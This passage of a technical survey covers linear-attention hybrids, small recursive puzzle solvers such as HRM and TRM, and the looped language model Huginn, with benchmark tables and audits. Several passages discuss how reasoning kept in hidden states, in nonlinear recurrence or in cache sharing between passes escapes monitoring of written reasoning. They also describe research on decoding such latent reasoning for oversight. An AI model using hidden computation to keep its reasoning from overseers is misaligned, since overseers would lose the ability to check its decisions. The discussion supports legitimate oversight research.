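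Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, use gated DeltaNet. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) combined KDA with attention in a 48-billion-weight model at the Chinese lab Moonshot. The model used up to 75% less KV cache and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. Moonshot then scaled up the design in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights (Kimi, 2026). According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 layers use KDA and 24 use attention. Raschka interprets most of K3's design as an attempt to improve efficiency. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, keeps the 69 KDA layers and reduces the computation in the 24 attention layers by letting each token attend to at most 2,048 selected positions.

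Hybrids can also do things that neither part can do alone. Suppose a program stores a long list of bits, sets five variables to positions in the list, swaps the variables many times and then asks for the bit at the first variable's position. Recurrent layers can follow the swaps, and attention can fetch the bit. Merrill, Li and colleagues trained small networks on this task. The hybrid stayed essentially perfect up to 128 swaps and 128 bits, while the transformer and the purely recurrent network got worse. The hybrid's success depended on negative eigenvalues. Without them, it scored 57% at the hardest setting, where guessing gives 50%.

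Most production models don't use negative eigenvalues. Merrill, Li and colleagues report that Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear all omit the extension that allows them, and *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) derives that the eigenvalues of standard KDA lie strictly between 0 and 1. On their own, the recurrent layers in these models can't track whether a light switch is on or off through arbitrarily many presses. Developers seem to have adopted recurrence because it uses little memory, and left most of its capacity for serial computation unused.

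### Effects on reasoning

The cleanest large comparison is between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3, two 7-billion-weight models from the Allen Institute for AI. The hybrid replaces three-quarters of the attention layers with gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues, and the two models are trained in nearly the same way. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. The table gives scores after the second stage of training.

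| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Programming | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 65.9 | 68.6 |
| MMLU Pro (harder exam questions) | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| DM Math (mathematics not used in development) | 23.8 | 23.7 |

Mathematics and programming barely improved, although they should have improved most if better state tracking were behind the gains. On RULER, a test of long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, against 70.9 for the comparison model. More than half of that gap comes from a different method of extending the context, since the hybrid scored 76.9 when both models used the same method.

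A smaller experiment by the same team supports the same conclusion. The team measured how many bits each model needed per byte of test text, where fewer is better, using models with 1 billion weights. The transformer needed 0.682, the hybrid with negative eigenvalues 0.669 and the hybrid without them 0.667. The hybrid therefore kept its advantage over the transformer even without negative eigenvalues, which provide the ability that the theory emphasises. Merrill, Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their explanation, though gated DeltaNet might have other advantages over attention that nobody has yet proved.

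*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) lets KDA's update rotate the state as well as reflect it. One layer can then track the 60 even shuffles of five objects, which combine in the same way as the rotations of an icosahedron. At 1.3 billion weights, the model was only about as good at language as standard KDA. The best sign of a benefit for reasoning comes from earlier work by Grazzi and colleagues, who found that negative eigenvalues improved DeltaNet's predictions of code and mathematics but slightly worsened its predictions of general text.

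With the same training recipe, Kimi Linear beat full attention on every task its developers tried, so hybrids don't have to sacrifice quality. But Kimi K3 still writes out its reasoning, and at launch it used its maximum thinking effort by default. Its recurrent layers reduce the compute and memory needed for long written reasoning but don't replace it.

### Inspecting a running state

A KV cache holds a separate entry for each past token, and attention weights show which entries a layer used at a given step. The weights are an imperfect guide to why a model did something, but they give an inspector a place to start. A recurrent layer adds every token to the same matrix, where later tokens weaken, overwrite or mix with what is already there. An inspector can still read the text, but can't look up which parts of it the layer has kept. Research on this is at an early stage. *Who Asks, Who Answers*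 (2026) studies how hybrids divide the work of retrieval, and finds that the recurrent layers help build the query that attention uses to search the text.

A running state is also harder to rewind than a KV cache. Software can cut the cache back to any earlier token, but it can return to an earlier state only if it saved a copy or recomputes it. Kimi notes that KDA creates problems for the usual way of reusing cached text, and its engineers had to write new software for it.

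However, the linear update restricts what a model can compute in its hidden state. The state never passes down to a lower layer, so information can still return to the bottom of the stack only through written tokens. Within each layer, a thousand updates can be combined into one. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues estimate that for texts of up to a million tokens, a linear recurrent network needs at most about three times the depth of a transformer, rather than a million sequential steps. A nonlinear recurrence has no such limit, since every token can add another dependent step that never appears in the text. If methods like ParaRNN make nonlinear layers efficient enough for large models, developers could remove this restriction without changing anything an overseer sees in the written reasoning.

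## Small recursive solvers on mazes, Sudoku and ARC

A recurrent layer that reads text makes one update per token, however hard the text is, but a puzzle solver should make more updates on harder puzzles. Since 2021, several groups have built small networks that take in a whole puzzle at once and revise their answer many times. Some of these networks beat far larger language models of the time on particular puzzles, and other researchers then analyzed them to find out why.

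### From small mazes to large ones

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a network trained on easy problems could solve harder ones just by running for longer. In its design, now known as a Deep Thinking network, an opening layer turns a maze image into a grid of numbers. A block of four layers updates this grid repeatedly with the same weights, and the closing layers mark which pixels lie on the shortest path. Each layer computes a pixel's new value from nearby pixels, using the same rule everywhere. The network therefore accepts mazes of any size, but information needs many updates to cross a large one.

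The networks were trained on 50,000 mazes of size 9×9 and tested on 10,000 of size 13×13, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the whole path. Recurrent networks trained with 20 updates solved about half of the larger mazes, and over 70% with five more updates at test time. A feedforward network can't be extended like this because it has no block to repeat. Sharing weights helped somewhat even at equal depth. With 44 layers each, the recurrent network solved 29.7% of the larger mazes and the feedforward one solved 22.5%.

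The same approach worked on strings of bits, where the network had to output at every position whether the number of 1s so far was odd. On a string longer than those in training, the network settled the early positions first and then the later ones, much as a person would.

### Overthinking

If these networks ran for too long, they lost answers they had already found. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) called this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* and made two changes to prevent it.

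The 2021 networks received the maze only at the start, so errors that built up in the state could gradually erase the information about the maze. Bansal and colleagues fed the maze back in at every update, a method they call recall. This changed the update from h(t+1) = f(h(t)) to h(t+1) = f(h(t), x), where h is the state and x is the maze.

The other change was to the training. A network that always runs for 30 updates can learn behaviour that works only at one particular update, such as the fifth. To prevent this, the training program picks two random numbers that add up to at most 30, such as 12 and 7. It runs the network for 12 updates, then trains the next 7 to reach the solution using the result as a new starting state. The network has no reliable way to count its updates, so it has to learn an update that improves any partial answer.

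With both changes, networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes. Networks with recall alone solved 83%, and those without recall solved none. The networks with both changes also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201 using 2,000 updates, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. The largest mazes they solved were 801×801, which took 20,000 updates, or about 100,000 layers.

In another test, Bansal and colleagues ran a network on one maze for 50 updates, then replaced its state with the state from a different maze. With recall, the network returned to the solution of the maze in its input. Its state settles at a point that depends on the input, as in an equilibrium model, so it needs no rule for when to stop.

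Mazes suit this design because a rule that looks only at neighbouring cells can solve them. The changes helped less on chess puzzles, where the board stays the same size as problems get harder, raising accuracy by about four percentage points. *DART* (2026), which continues the work on better training, attributes much of the remaining difficulty to the imbalance between valid and invalid solutions.

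### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, built a loop out of transformer layers. Their model, HRM, has 27 million weights in two modules, a slow one intended for planning and a fast one for detailed computation. It reads all the cells of a puzzle together and predicts all the cells of the answer at once. One forward pass works as follows:

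1. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle, its own previous state and the slow module's state.
2. The slow module updates its state once, using the fast module's result.
3. The model repeats both steps, then decodes the slow module's state into an answer.

HRM's two update speeds address the opposite problem to overthinking. An ordinary recurrent network may settle too early, after which further updates change almost nothing. In HRM, each update of the slow module changes the state towards which the fast module is settling, so the fast module's state starts changing again.

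To save memory, HRM's training backpropagates through only the last update of each module and treats everything before it as constant. Wang and colleagues justify this with the mathematics of equilibrium models. For the single unit with weight w, the exact effect of a small change in the weight is z·dw / (1 − w), and HRM's approximation leaves out the division by 1 − w. With w = 0.5 and z = 2, the approximation gives 2·dw instead of 4·dw, the right sign but half the size.

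Training also makes up to 16 passes over the same puzzle, each starting from the state where the last one ended. After each pass, it compares the answer with the solution and adjusts the weights. No training signal goes back to an earlier pass, so memory use does not grow with the number of passes. Each pass runs through 24 layers, so 16 passes run through 384.

HRM also learns when to stop. After each pass, an extra output estimates the values of stopping and continuing. The value of stopping is 1 if the current answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The value of continuing is the higher of the two estimates at the next pass. If the estimates are 0.6 for stopping and 0.8 for continuing, the model runs another pass. Training sometimes forces extra passes so that the model learns their value.

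Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) explains in *Less is More* that HRM used this learned halting only in training. When training on Sudoku, the model averaged fewer than two passes per puzzle, which left more time for other puzzles, but in the tests it always ran all 16. Halting could therefore affect the reported scores only through training. In a separate experiment, however, Wang and colleagues showed that halting could save computation at test time with little loss of accuracy.

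For Sudoku, HRM trained on 1,000 very hard puzzles and shuffled versions of them. A good solver program has to backtrack from a wrong guess about 22 times on a typical puzzle in this collection. For mazes, HRM trained on 1,000 30×30 mazes whose shortest path was longer than 110 steps. It solved 55.0% of the test Sudokus and 74.5% of the test mazes. A transformer of the same size, trained on the same data to answer in one pass, solved none of the test Sudokus or mazes.

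The HRM paper also advertises nearly perfect Sudoku accuracy from 1,000 examples. That result comes from an experiment with about 3.8 million training puzzles.

### An audit on ARC

HRM attracted the most attention for its score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after an unstated change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3% on the public evaluation tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 34.5%.

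*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, a later analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, explains that HRM doesn't receive the example pairs when it answers, only the new grid and an ID code for the task and any rotation or recolouring of the grid. Training includes the example pairs from the evaluation tasks, so the network learns in advance which change each ID stands for. The test answers stay hidden, so this isn't cheating, but HRM can't attempt a new task until it has trained on that task's examples.

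ARC Prize changed one part of the system at a time.

| Change to HRM | Result on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Allow two passes per puzzle in training instead of one | Up 13 points |
| Allow eight passes in training instead of one | Score doubles |
| Always train with 16 passes, without learned halting | Down by a few points at most |
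| Train only on the 400 evaluation tasks, without 560 others | Down from 41% to 31% |
| Make 30 variants of each task instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best score |

The division into slow and fast modules therefore contributed little. Wang and colleagues had supported the division by comparing the model with the mouse brain. After training, the slow module's activity varied along about three times as many dimensions as the fast module's, and they found a similar ratio between areas of mouse cortex. They acknowledged that this evidence was only correlational.

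The repeated passes mattered much more, but mainly during training. When both networks answered in a single pass, one trained with up to 16 passes beat one trained with a single pass by more than 15 points. As with the attractor model, refinement during training seems to have taught the network to make a better first guess.

ARC may be a poor test of long deliberation. Wang and colleagues found that extra passes at test time helped considerably on Sudoku but barely on ARC, where they think most solutions need only a few changes to the grid. So the audit shows that HRM's ARC score is weak evidence of deep reasoning, but it has little bearing on HRM's Sudoku score.

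HRM can also settle on a wrong answer. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that the model has several stable states for a puzzle, some of which decode to wrong solutions. It keeps the first one it reaches, which is usually the nearest to its starting state. Hopfield's networks could similarly settle in unintended valleys.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau kept the repeated supervision and removed most of the rest. The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has one network of two layers and keeps two states. One is the current answer, y, and the other is a set of working notes, z. With x as the puzzle, the whole loop is short:

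```
start from fixed values of y and z
repeat up to 16 times:
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:
            z = net(x, y, z)     # improve the notes
        y = net(y, z)            # revise the answer
    in training only:
        compare decode(y) with the solution
        adjust the weights
        stop early if y is predicted to be correct
return decode(y)
```

TRM uses the same weights to improve the notes and revise the answer. The input includes the puzzle only when the network updates the notes, which lets it distinguish the two tasks. TRM also has a simpler halting method than HRM. It uses a single estimate of whether the answer is correct, while HRM needed a second forward pass at every training step to estimate the value of continuing. When Jolicoeur-Martineau removed early stopping from the training, TRM did significantly worse on new puzzles.

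The most important change was to the training signal. HRM's approximation assumes that the state has settled, but Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that it almost certainly hasn't after so few updates. TRM's training backpropagates through all seven updates in the last of the three rounds, so it doesn't need this assumption. The table shows Jolicoeur-Martineau's results on Sudoku with individual design choices undone.

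| Version of TRM | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Full design | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4% |
| Four layers, with half as many updates to the notes | 79.5% |
| Attention between cells, in place of a fixed mixing layer | 74.7% |
| Two rounds with two updates to the notes in each | 73.7% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| HRM's approximate training signal | 56.5% |

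With HRM's approximation, TRM scores only slightly above HRM's 55.0%, so the approximation was probably HRM's biggest weakness on Sudoku. Reducing the number of updates also lowered accuracy by almost 14 points, which supports the idea that these puzzles need many dependent steps.

Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle. ARC allows two attempts at each answer, so the network answered 1,000 variants of each task and submitted its two most common answers.

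| Design | Weights | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one pass | 27M | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27M | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7M | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5M–19M | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

The version that did best on Sudoku failed on every maze, so even among puzzles the best design depends on the task. It is unclear why such a small network works better than a larger one. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise the few training examples, but has no theory to support this. Replacing the loop with an equilibrium solver made training slower and the results worse.

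*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) audited a trained TRM published by ARC Prize. The model scored 40.0% when it voted across 1,000 variants of each puzzle and 29.25% when it answered once. With a wrong or blank puzzle ID, it scored zero. The first of its four recursion steps gave 38.25%, and the other three raised that to 40.5%. These results agree with the audit of HRM, though Roye-Azar and colleagues limit their conclusions to this one network and benchmark.

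### From puzzles to text

HRM and TRM fill in a whole answer at once, while a language model writes one token at a time, using only the tokens before it. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2026) adapts TRM to work this way and compares it with an ordinary transformer and a Universal Transformer, which repeats a single layer. Each network gets the same number of layer evaluations. The table shows the percentage of characters each got right on three simple tasks.

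| Network | Addition | Copying | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Universal Transformer | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Adapted TRM | 12% | 11% | 10% |

The adapted TRM performed close to chance, even at copying. Rauba and colleagues had to stop it from looking ahead and from carrying its state over from one pass to the next so that it would write tokens in order. The carried state was central to the original training method, so the result may be better evidence about TRM without it than about loops in language models. Another network in their study, which kept its answer and notes separate but had no inner loop, was among the best.

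HRM's developers had more success with a different adaptation, *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model with a billion weights on 40 billion distinct tokens for about $1,500. For each token, the fast module updates three times and the slow module once, and then both do so again. The training signal covers the last two updates early in training and the last five later.

The main comparison is between HRM-Text and models that used 96 to 432 times as much training computation. But HRM-Text also changed the training data and objective. It was trained only on question-answer pairs, to predict only the answers, and it could process each question in both directions. A more useful test adds these changes one at a time to an ordinary transformer, with equal training computation.

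| Model with a billion weights | MMLU (exam questions) | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer that predicts questions and answers | 40.6% | 48.4% | 35.4% |
| Predicts only the answers | 47.7% | 69.8% | 47.0% |
| Also reads questions in both directions | 53.2% | 75.1% | 48.4% |
| Also uses the HRM design | 60.7% | 84.5% | 56.2% |

About 27 of the 36 points gained on school maths came before the HRM design was added. Adding it improved every score by about 8 or 9 points with the same amount of training computation. This is the best evidence so far that this kind of loop can help outside puzzles. But the evidence comes from a single small model, and training on questions and answers resembles taking these tests.

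TRM's simplifications didn't carry over. With a billion weights and the same training computation, TRM trained unstably and scored 67.6% on school maths. At 600 million weights it roughly matched HRM but needed twice as much training computation. Wang and colleagues left out learned halting to keep the design simple, so HRM-Text spends the same number of updates on every token, easy or hard.

Long thinking passages were removed from the training data to make the model rely on its internal computation. Some of the data still contained ordinary worked solutions, so the maths scores don't show how much the model can work out without writing steps down.

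*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning in hidden states removes the "most accessible audit trail". Software can decode TRM's current answer after every round, as with the attractor model, but it cannot read the notes in z directly. This matters little for Sudoku, because anyone can check a finished grid against the rules. It would matter much more if a similar loop chose an action whose consequences were hard to check.

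### Few weights, narrow skills

TRM beat DeepSeek R1 on both ARC benchmarks with about a hundred-thousandth as many weights. But it uses each layer 336 times to produce one answer (16 passes of 21 updates), and voting over 1,000 variants raises that to 336,000. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should compare looped models with ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation, as well as with ones that have the same number of weights.

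HRM also scored lower than Claude Opus 4.8 at an equal or higher cost per task. ARC Prize spent $1.48 per task to run HRM on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, where it scored 32%. In results quoted in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, Opus scored 88.0% for $0.67 per task at its lowest effort setting. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2% and Opus 62%, both for $1.68 per task. The HRM figures include all of its training, while Opus had already gone through far more expensive training before the test, so HRM is much cheaper to build but not cheaper per answer.

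General models were ahead even when TRM appeared. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's own comparison, Grok-4 scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and TRM scored 44.6%. The gap has since become much wider. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with unfamiliar games whose rules and goal the player has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when the software kept the model's hidden reasoning state between requests, and at most 62.7% when the model could carry forward only its own written notes. The published TRM can't attempt these games because it only turns one grid into another, for tasks it has already trained on.

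The small solvers provide good evidence that a loop can do a lot of serial computation with few weights when all the problems are of one kind, but little evidence of broad reasoning. HRM and TRM were tested on Sudokus and mazes of the same size as those they were trained on, so their scores don't show whether they learned a method that works on larger ones. The older Deep Thinking networks, which have a simpler design and a rule that uses only nearby pixels, solved mazes larger than those they were trained on.

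## Huginn: a language model that repeats its middle layers

HRM and TRM repeat a small network over a whole puzzle. Language models can repeat layers in much the same way, and the idea predates both solvers. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) replaced the transformer's stack of different layers with one block that runs several times. In 2025, another group used a repeated block in Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion weights. Users can choose how many times Huginn repeats its middle layers before it produces each token.

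### The Universal Transformer

The Universal Transformer revises the vectors at all positions of the text at once on each pass. It uses the same weights every time but adds a code for the pass number, so the block can behave differently on early and late passes.

Some words need more computation than others, so the model can also learn when to stop processing each one. It uses a method that Alex Graves devised for recurrent networks in 2016, which estimates a halting probability for each position after every pass. A position that has halted keeps its vector while the others continue.

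Dehghani and colleagues tested this on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question about short stories. An ordinary transformer trained on all 20 kinds got 22.1% of the answers wrong, while a Universal Transformer with halting got 0.29% wrong. The Universal Transformer averaged 2.3 passes per position on questions that depend on one fact in the story, 3.1 on questions that depend on two and 3.8 on questions that depend on three.

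Learned halting slightly worsened translation, and *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) quotes a later halting method's developers, who called the original "notably unstable". Many later versions kept the repeated block but dropped the halting.

### Huginn's design

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, gave Huginn only eight layers: two opening layers, a core of four that repeats, and two closing layers. To predict the next token, the model works as follows:

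```
e = opening(text)
s = random numbers
repeat r times:
    s = core(e, s)
return closing(s)      # probabilities for the next token
```

Each pass through the core adds four layers, so r passes make 2 + 4r + 2 layers in all. One pass gives 8 layers, 8 passes give 36, 32 passes give 132 and 64 passes give 260.

The core receives e, the output of the opening layers, on every pass. The same technique, called recall, kept Bansal and colleagues' maze solvers from losing their answers. Geiping and colleagues compare the loop to gradient descent, which finds the lowest point of a curve by repeatedly stepping downhill. Each step requires measuring the slope, so the data that define the curve must be available every time.

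The random starting state has a related purpose. If the model has to reach a good prediction from any starting state, its final state should depend only on the text. Geiping and colleagues also tried giving the core the pass number as an input, as the Universal Transformer does, but the resulting models didn't work with more passes than they had trained with.

### Training

During training, the software draws a random number of passes for each batch of text. The average is about 32. Most draws are lower, but by the paper's formula roughly one in twenty is above 64. Backpropagation covers only the last eight passes, so memory use doesn't grow with the total number. The opening layers still get a training signal from every batch because their output enters each of those eight passes.

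Huginn trained on about 800 billion tokens of web text, scientific writing and code, weighted heavily toward code and mathematics. The run took about ten days on 4,096 AMD graphics processors at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Because the model uses the core's weights many times per token, Geiping and colleagues estimate that training it took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary transformer with 32 billion weights.

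The first two training attempts failed, although small test models had trained well with almost any arrangement. In the first, the passes mixed information between positions until all tokens had nearly the same hidden state. In the second, the core learned to ignore the state from the previous pass. The model's predictions were no better after 32 passes than after one, so it was effectively an ordinary eight-layer network. The third attempt succeeded with a lower learning rate and more frequent normalisation, which rescales the vectors to a standard size.

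### Scores as the passes increase

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score 25%. SciQ tests recall of science facts, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage, and ARC-Challenge contains harder school science questions (it is unrelated to ARC-AGI).

| Passes | Layers run | SciQ | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
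|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 47.1 | 29.3 | 24.1 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 20 | 80.0 | 43.5 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| 8 | 36 | 92.1 | 58.5 | 35.2 | 25.3 |
| 16 | 68 | 93.9 | 64.7 | 37.7 | 31.3 |
| 32 | 132 | 93.5 | 65.2 | 38.2 | 31.4 |

Huginn's score on SciQ is close to its peak after 8 passes, and its scores on the other three change little after 16. Its mathematics and programming scores keep improving for longer. Huginn solved none of the school maths problems in GSM8K with one pass and 42% with 32 passes, writing out its steps in both cases. Scores typically stop rising at around 64 to 72 passes.

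The number of useful passes also depends on the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 passes when the prompt contained no example questions, and after about 32 passes when it contained 25 to 50. The model seems to use the extra passes to process the examples.

To separate the effect of the loop from that of the data, Geiping and colleagues trained the same eight layers on the same text with a single pass. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved 10.2% of GSM8K, compared with 2.2% for the single-pass model, and scored 80.6% on SciQ, compared with 73.2%. But the looped model also used far more computation, and Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet made a precise comparison with ordinary transformers at equal computation.

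The paper's results allow a rough comparison. A version of OLMo 2 with 32 billion weights, also trained on about 800 billion tokens, scored 59.5% on MMLU, compared with Huginn's 31.4%, but only 32.4% on GSM8K, where Huginn scored 42.1%. This fits the idea that loops help with reasoning more than with storing facts, although the emphasis on mathematical text in Huginn's training data could explain some of the difference.

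Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested Huginn's design choices separately in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*. They trained models that each had 730 million weights and ran through 112 layers. They started from the design of Ouro, another family of looped models, which repeats all its layers and receives the prompt only at the start.

| Change | Competition maths (MATH500) | School maths (GSM8K) | Mixed reasoning (BBH) | Programming (HumanEval+) |
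|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole stack, as in Ouro | 20.8% | 55.0% | 45.8% | 29.9% |
| Repeat only the middle layers | 32.8% | 62.0% | 48.3% | 28.7% |
| Also feed in the opening layers' output on every pass | 29.2% | 59.5% | 54.9% | 34.2% |

Repeating only the middle layers gave the largest gain in mathematics. Feeding the input back in helped with tasks that depend on details in the prompt, such as a program's specification, but slightly reduced performance in mathematics. The random starting state gave no consistent benefit. These smaller models also beat Huginn on GSM8K after training on fewer tokens, so Huginn's scores are a poor guide to what its design can achieve.

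### Stopping early

Huginn has no learned halting mechanism, but software can stop the loop when the probabilities for the next token barely change from one pass to the next. With this rule, the model used on average 3.5 more passes for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics.

Early exit reduces accuracy only slightly if the rule is cautious. On GSM8K, a version of Huginn that averages the weights from its last checkpoints scored 46.6% without early exit. It scored 44.4% when it stopped once its probabilities had settled, and 46.1% when it stopped once the hidden state had nearly stopped changing. Stopping when the top-ranked token had stayed the same for five passes gave only 26.5%. Evidently the top-ranked token can stay the same for several passes and then change, and one wrong token can ruin a written solution.

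The savings matter because the passes have to run one after another. On a single graphics card, an unoptimised version of Huginn produced 1,327 tokens per second with 4 passes and 201 with 32.

### Sharing the cache between passes

An ordinary transformer stores one set of keys and values per layer for each token. A looped model normally stores another set for each looped layer on every pass, because the hidden state changes each time. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) says this can make many loops impractical on devices with little memory. With 32 passes, Huginn's four core layers would store 128 sets per token.

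Geiping and colleagues instead gave each core layer a fixed number of slots, k, and reused them. Pass i reads and writes slot i mod k, the remainder when i is divided by k. With four slots, passes 1, 5, 9, ..., 29 all use slot 1, and each overwrites the previous one's results. After 32 passes, the slots hold the results of passes 29 to 32, and the core stores 16 sets per token instead of 128.

When the model starts on a new token, its first pass reads slot 1 of the earlier tokens. Because passes share slots, slot 1 holds the results of pass 29 instead of pass 1, so even the first pass can use nearly final results.

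Huginn can share keys and values between passes without any special training because the same weights produce them on every pass, so entries from different passes are compatible. On GSM8K, the averaged version scored 47.1% with four slots, about the same as without sharing.

Sharing also lets late results for one token feed into early passes on the next, without going through the written words. That token's late results can then feed into early passes on the token after it, so the chain of dependent steps can keep growing as the text gets longer. This matters for any attempt to limit how much hidden computation a model can do.

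### Movement inside the loop

Geiping and colleagues tracked each token's hidden state over repeated passes and measured its distance from the state after 128 passes. For many tokens, the state settled. For others, such as the "3" in a maths problem about a three-egg omelette, it kept circling in what they call an orbit. For a few, it drifted steadily in one direction, which the model could perhaps use to count its passes. A given token's state followed similar paths from different random starting states.

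Those were selected examples. A broader study by Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models on 256 GSM8K problems and found that orbits are rare. Hidden states quickly approached fixed points in Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use a loop, but kept drifting in Ouro.

A loop that has settled can still change its state within each pass. Suppose one layer adds 1 to a number and the next layer halves it. Starting from 0, the number becomes 1, 0.5, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, approaching a cycle in which the first layer outputs 2 and the second outputs 1. These are the two layers' fixed points, and each pass then ends at 1. Blayney and colleagues found the same pattern in the three models that settled, where each layer of the block approaches its own fixed point.

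They also measured how widely each layer spreads its attention over the text. In an ordinary transformer, this spread changes in a characteristic way from the first layer to the last. In Ouro and Parcae, each pass went through a similar sequence of changes, as if the model were rerunning a whole feedforward network. Huginn also repeated a sequence, but it didn't resemble that of any feedforward model they knew.

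The repetitions do improve Huginn's hidden states. Blayney and colleagues trained simple classifiers to pick the answers to science questions from those states, and the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply over the first ten or so passes before levelling off.

### The search for a hidden chain of thought

A model that repeats its layers might work through a problem in distinct steps, as it would when writing out its reasoning. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi et al., 2025) argues that looped models can in theory simulate a chain of thought. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang et al., 2025) looks for signs that Huginn does this in practice.

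Researchers gave Huginn problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to reply with only the answer. It got 19% right, and they analysed 67 correct cases in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits. After each pass, they used two methods to translate the hidden state into a ranking of possible next tokens. The logit lens applies only the model's final output step, and the coda lens runs the closing layers before that step.

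For problems like 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result, 6, and the final answer, 7, rose quickly in the ranking together, with the final answer ahead. A hidden chain of thought should make 6 rise first and 7 later. The two swapped places around the sixth pass in most cases, which might mean that the model rechecks its answer, but Lu and colleagues didn't investigate this further.

The loop was also a poor replacement for written steps. When Huginn had to answer GSM8K problems directly, without writing out its reasoning, it solved 3.1% with 4 passes, 4.9% with 32 and no more with 256. So the gains from extra passes on GSM8K depend on written reasoning, and each pass may help by improving the next written step.

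Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) found more signs that the loop does useful work in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. They decoded the predictions of eight looped models after every pass. Six had already settled on 76–89% of their tokens after the first pass, while Huginn had settled on only a third and took 8 to 11 of its 16 passes to reach 90%. When a text contained the answer to a question, Huginn's attention to that answer also grew gradually over the passes.

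But harder problems didn't make the models revise more. The number of changes in the top-ranked token was almost the same at the easiest and hardest levels of a mathematics test. Huginn was an exception on plain arithmetic, where its changes per token rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the numbers grew from one digit to three. A hard problem may still consist mostly of easy tokens, so an average over all tokens could hide extra changes at a few of them.

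These experiments fit the view that Huginn gradually refines a guess better than the view that it works through a sequence of separate thoughts. Lu and colleagues caution that their methods could miss a subtler or more spread-out chain of thought. Other models may be easier to decode. According to work that Olszowiec and colleagues summarise, Ouro's states can be decoded directly, while one newer decoding method works over only about two passes in Huginn.

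Geiping and colleagues acknowledge the concern that hidden reasoning is harder to oversee than text. They reply that ordinary transformers also compute in hidden layers, and that methods for interpreting those layers should work on loops too. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that overseers would need to choose these methods carefully. On an arithmetic problem, the logit lens decoded the state at the last core layer into unrelated words such as "friendships" and "unity", while the coda lens decoded the same state into digits.

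### Running past the trained number of passes

A loop that works for the number of passes used in training may fail when run for more. Ouro was trained with four passes. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* that the accuracy of Ouro's 1.4-billion-weight version on GSM8K had dropped 20.47% from its peak by the eighth pass.

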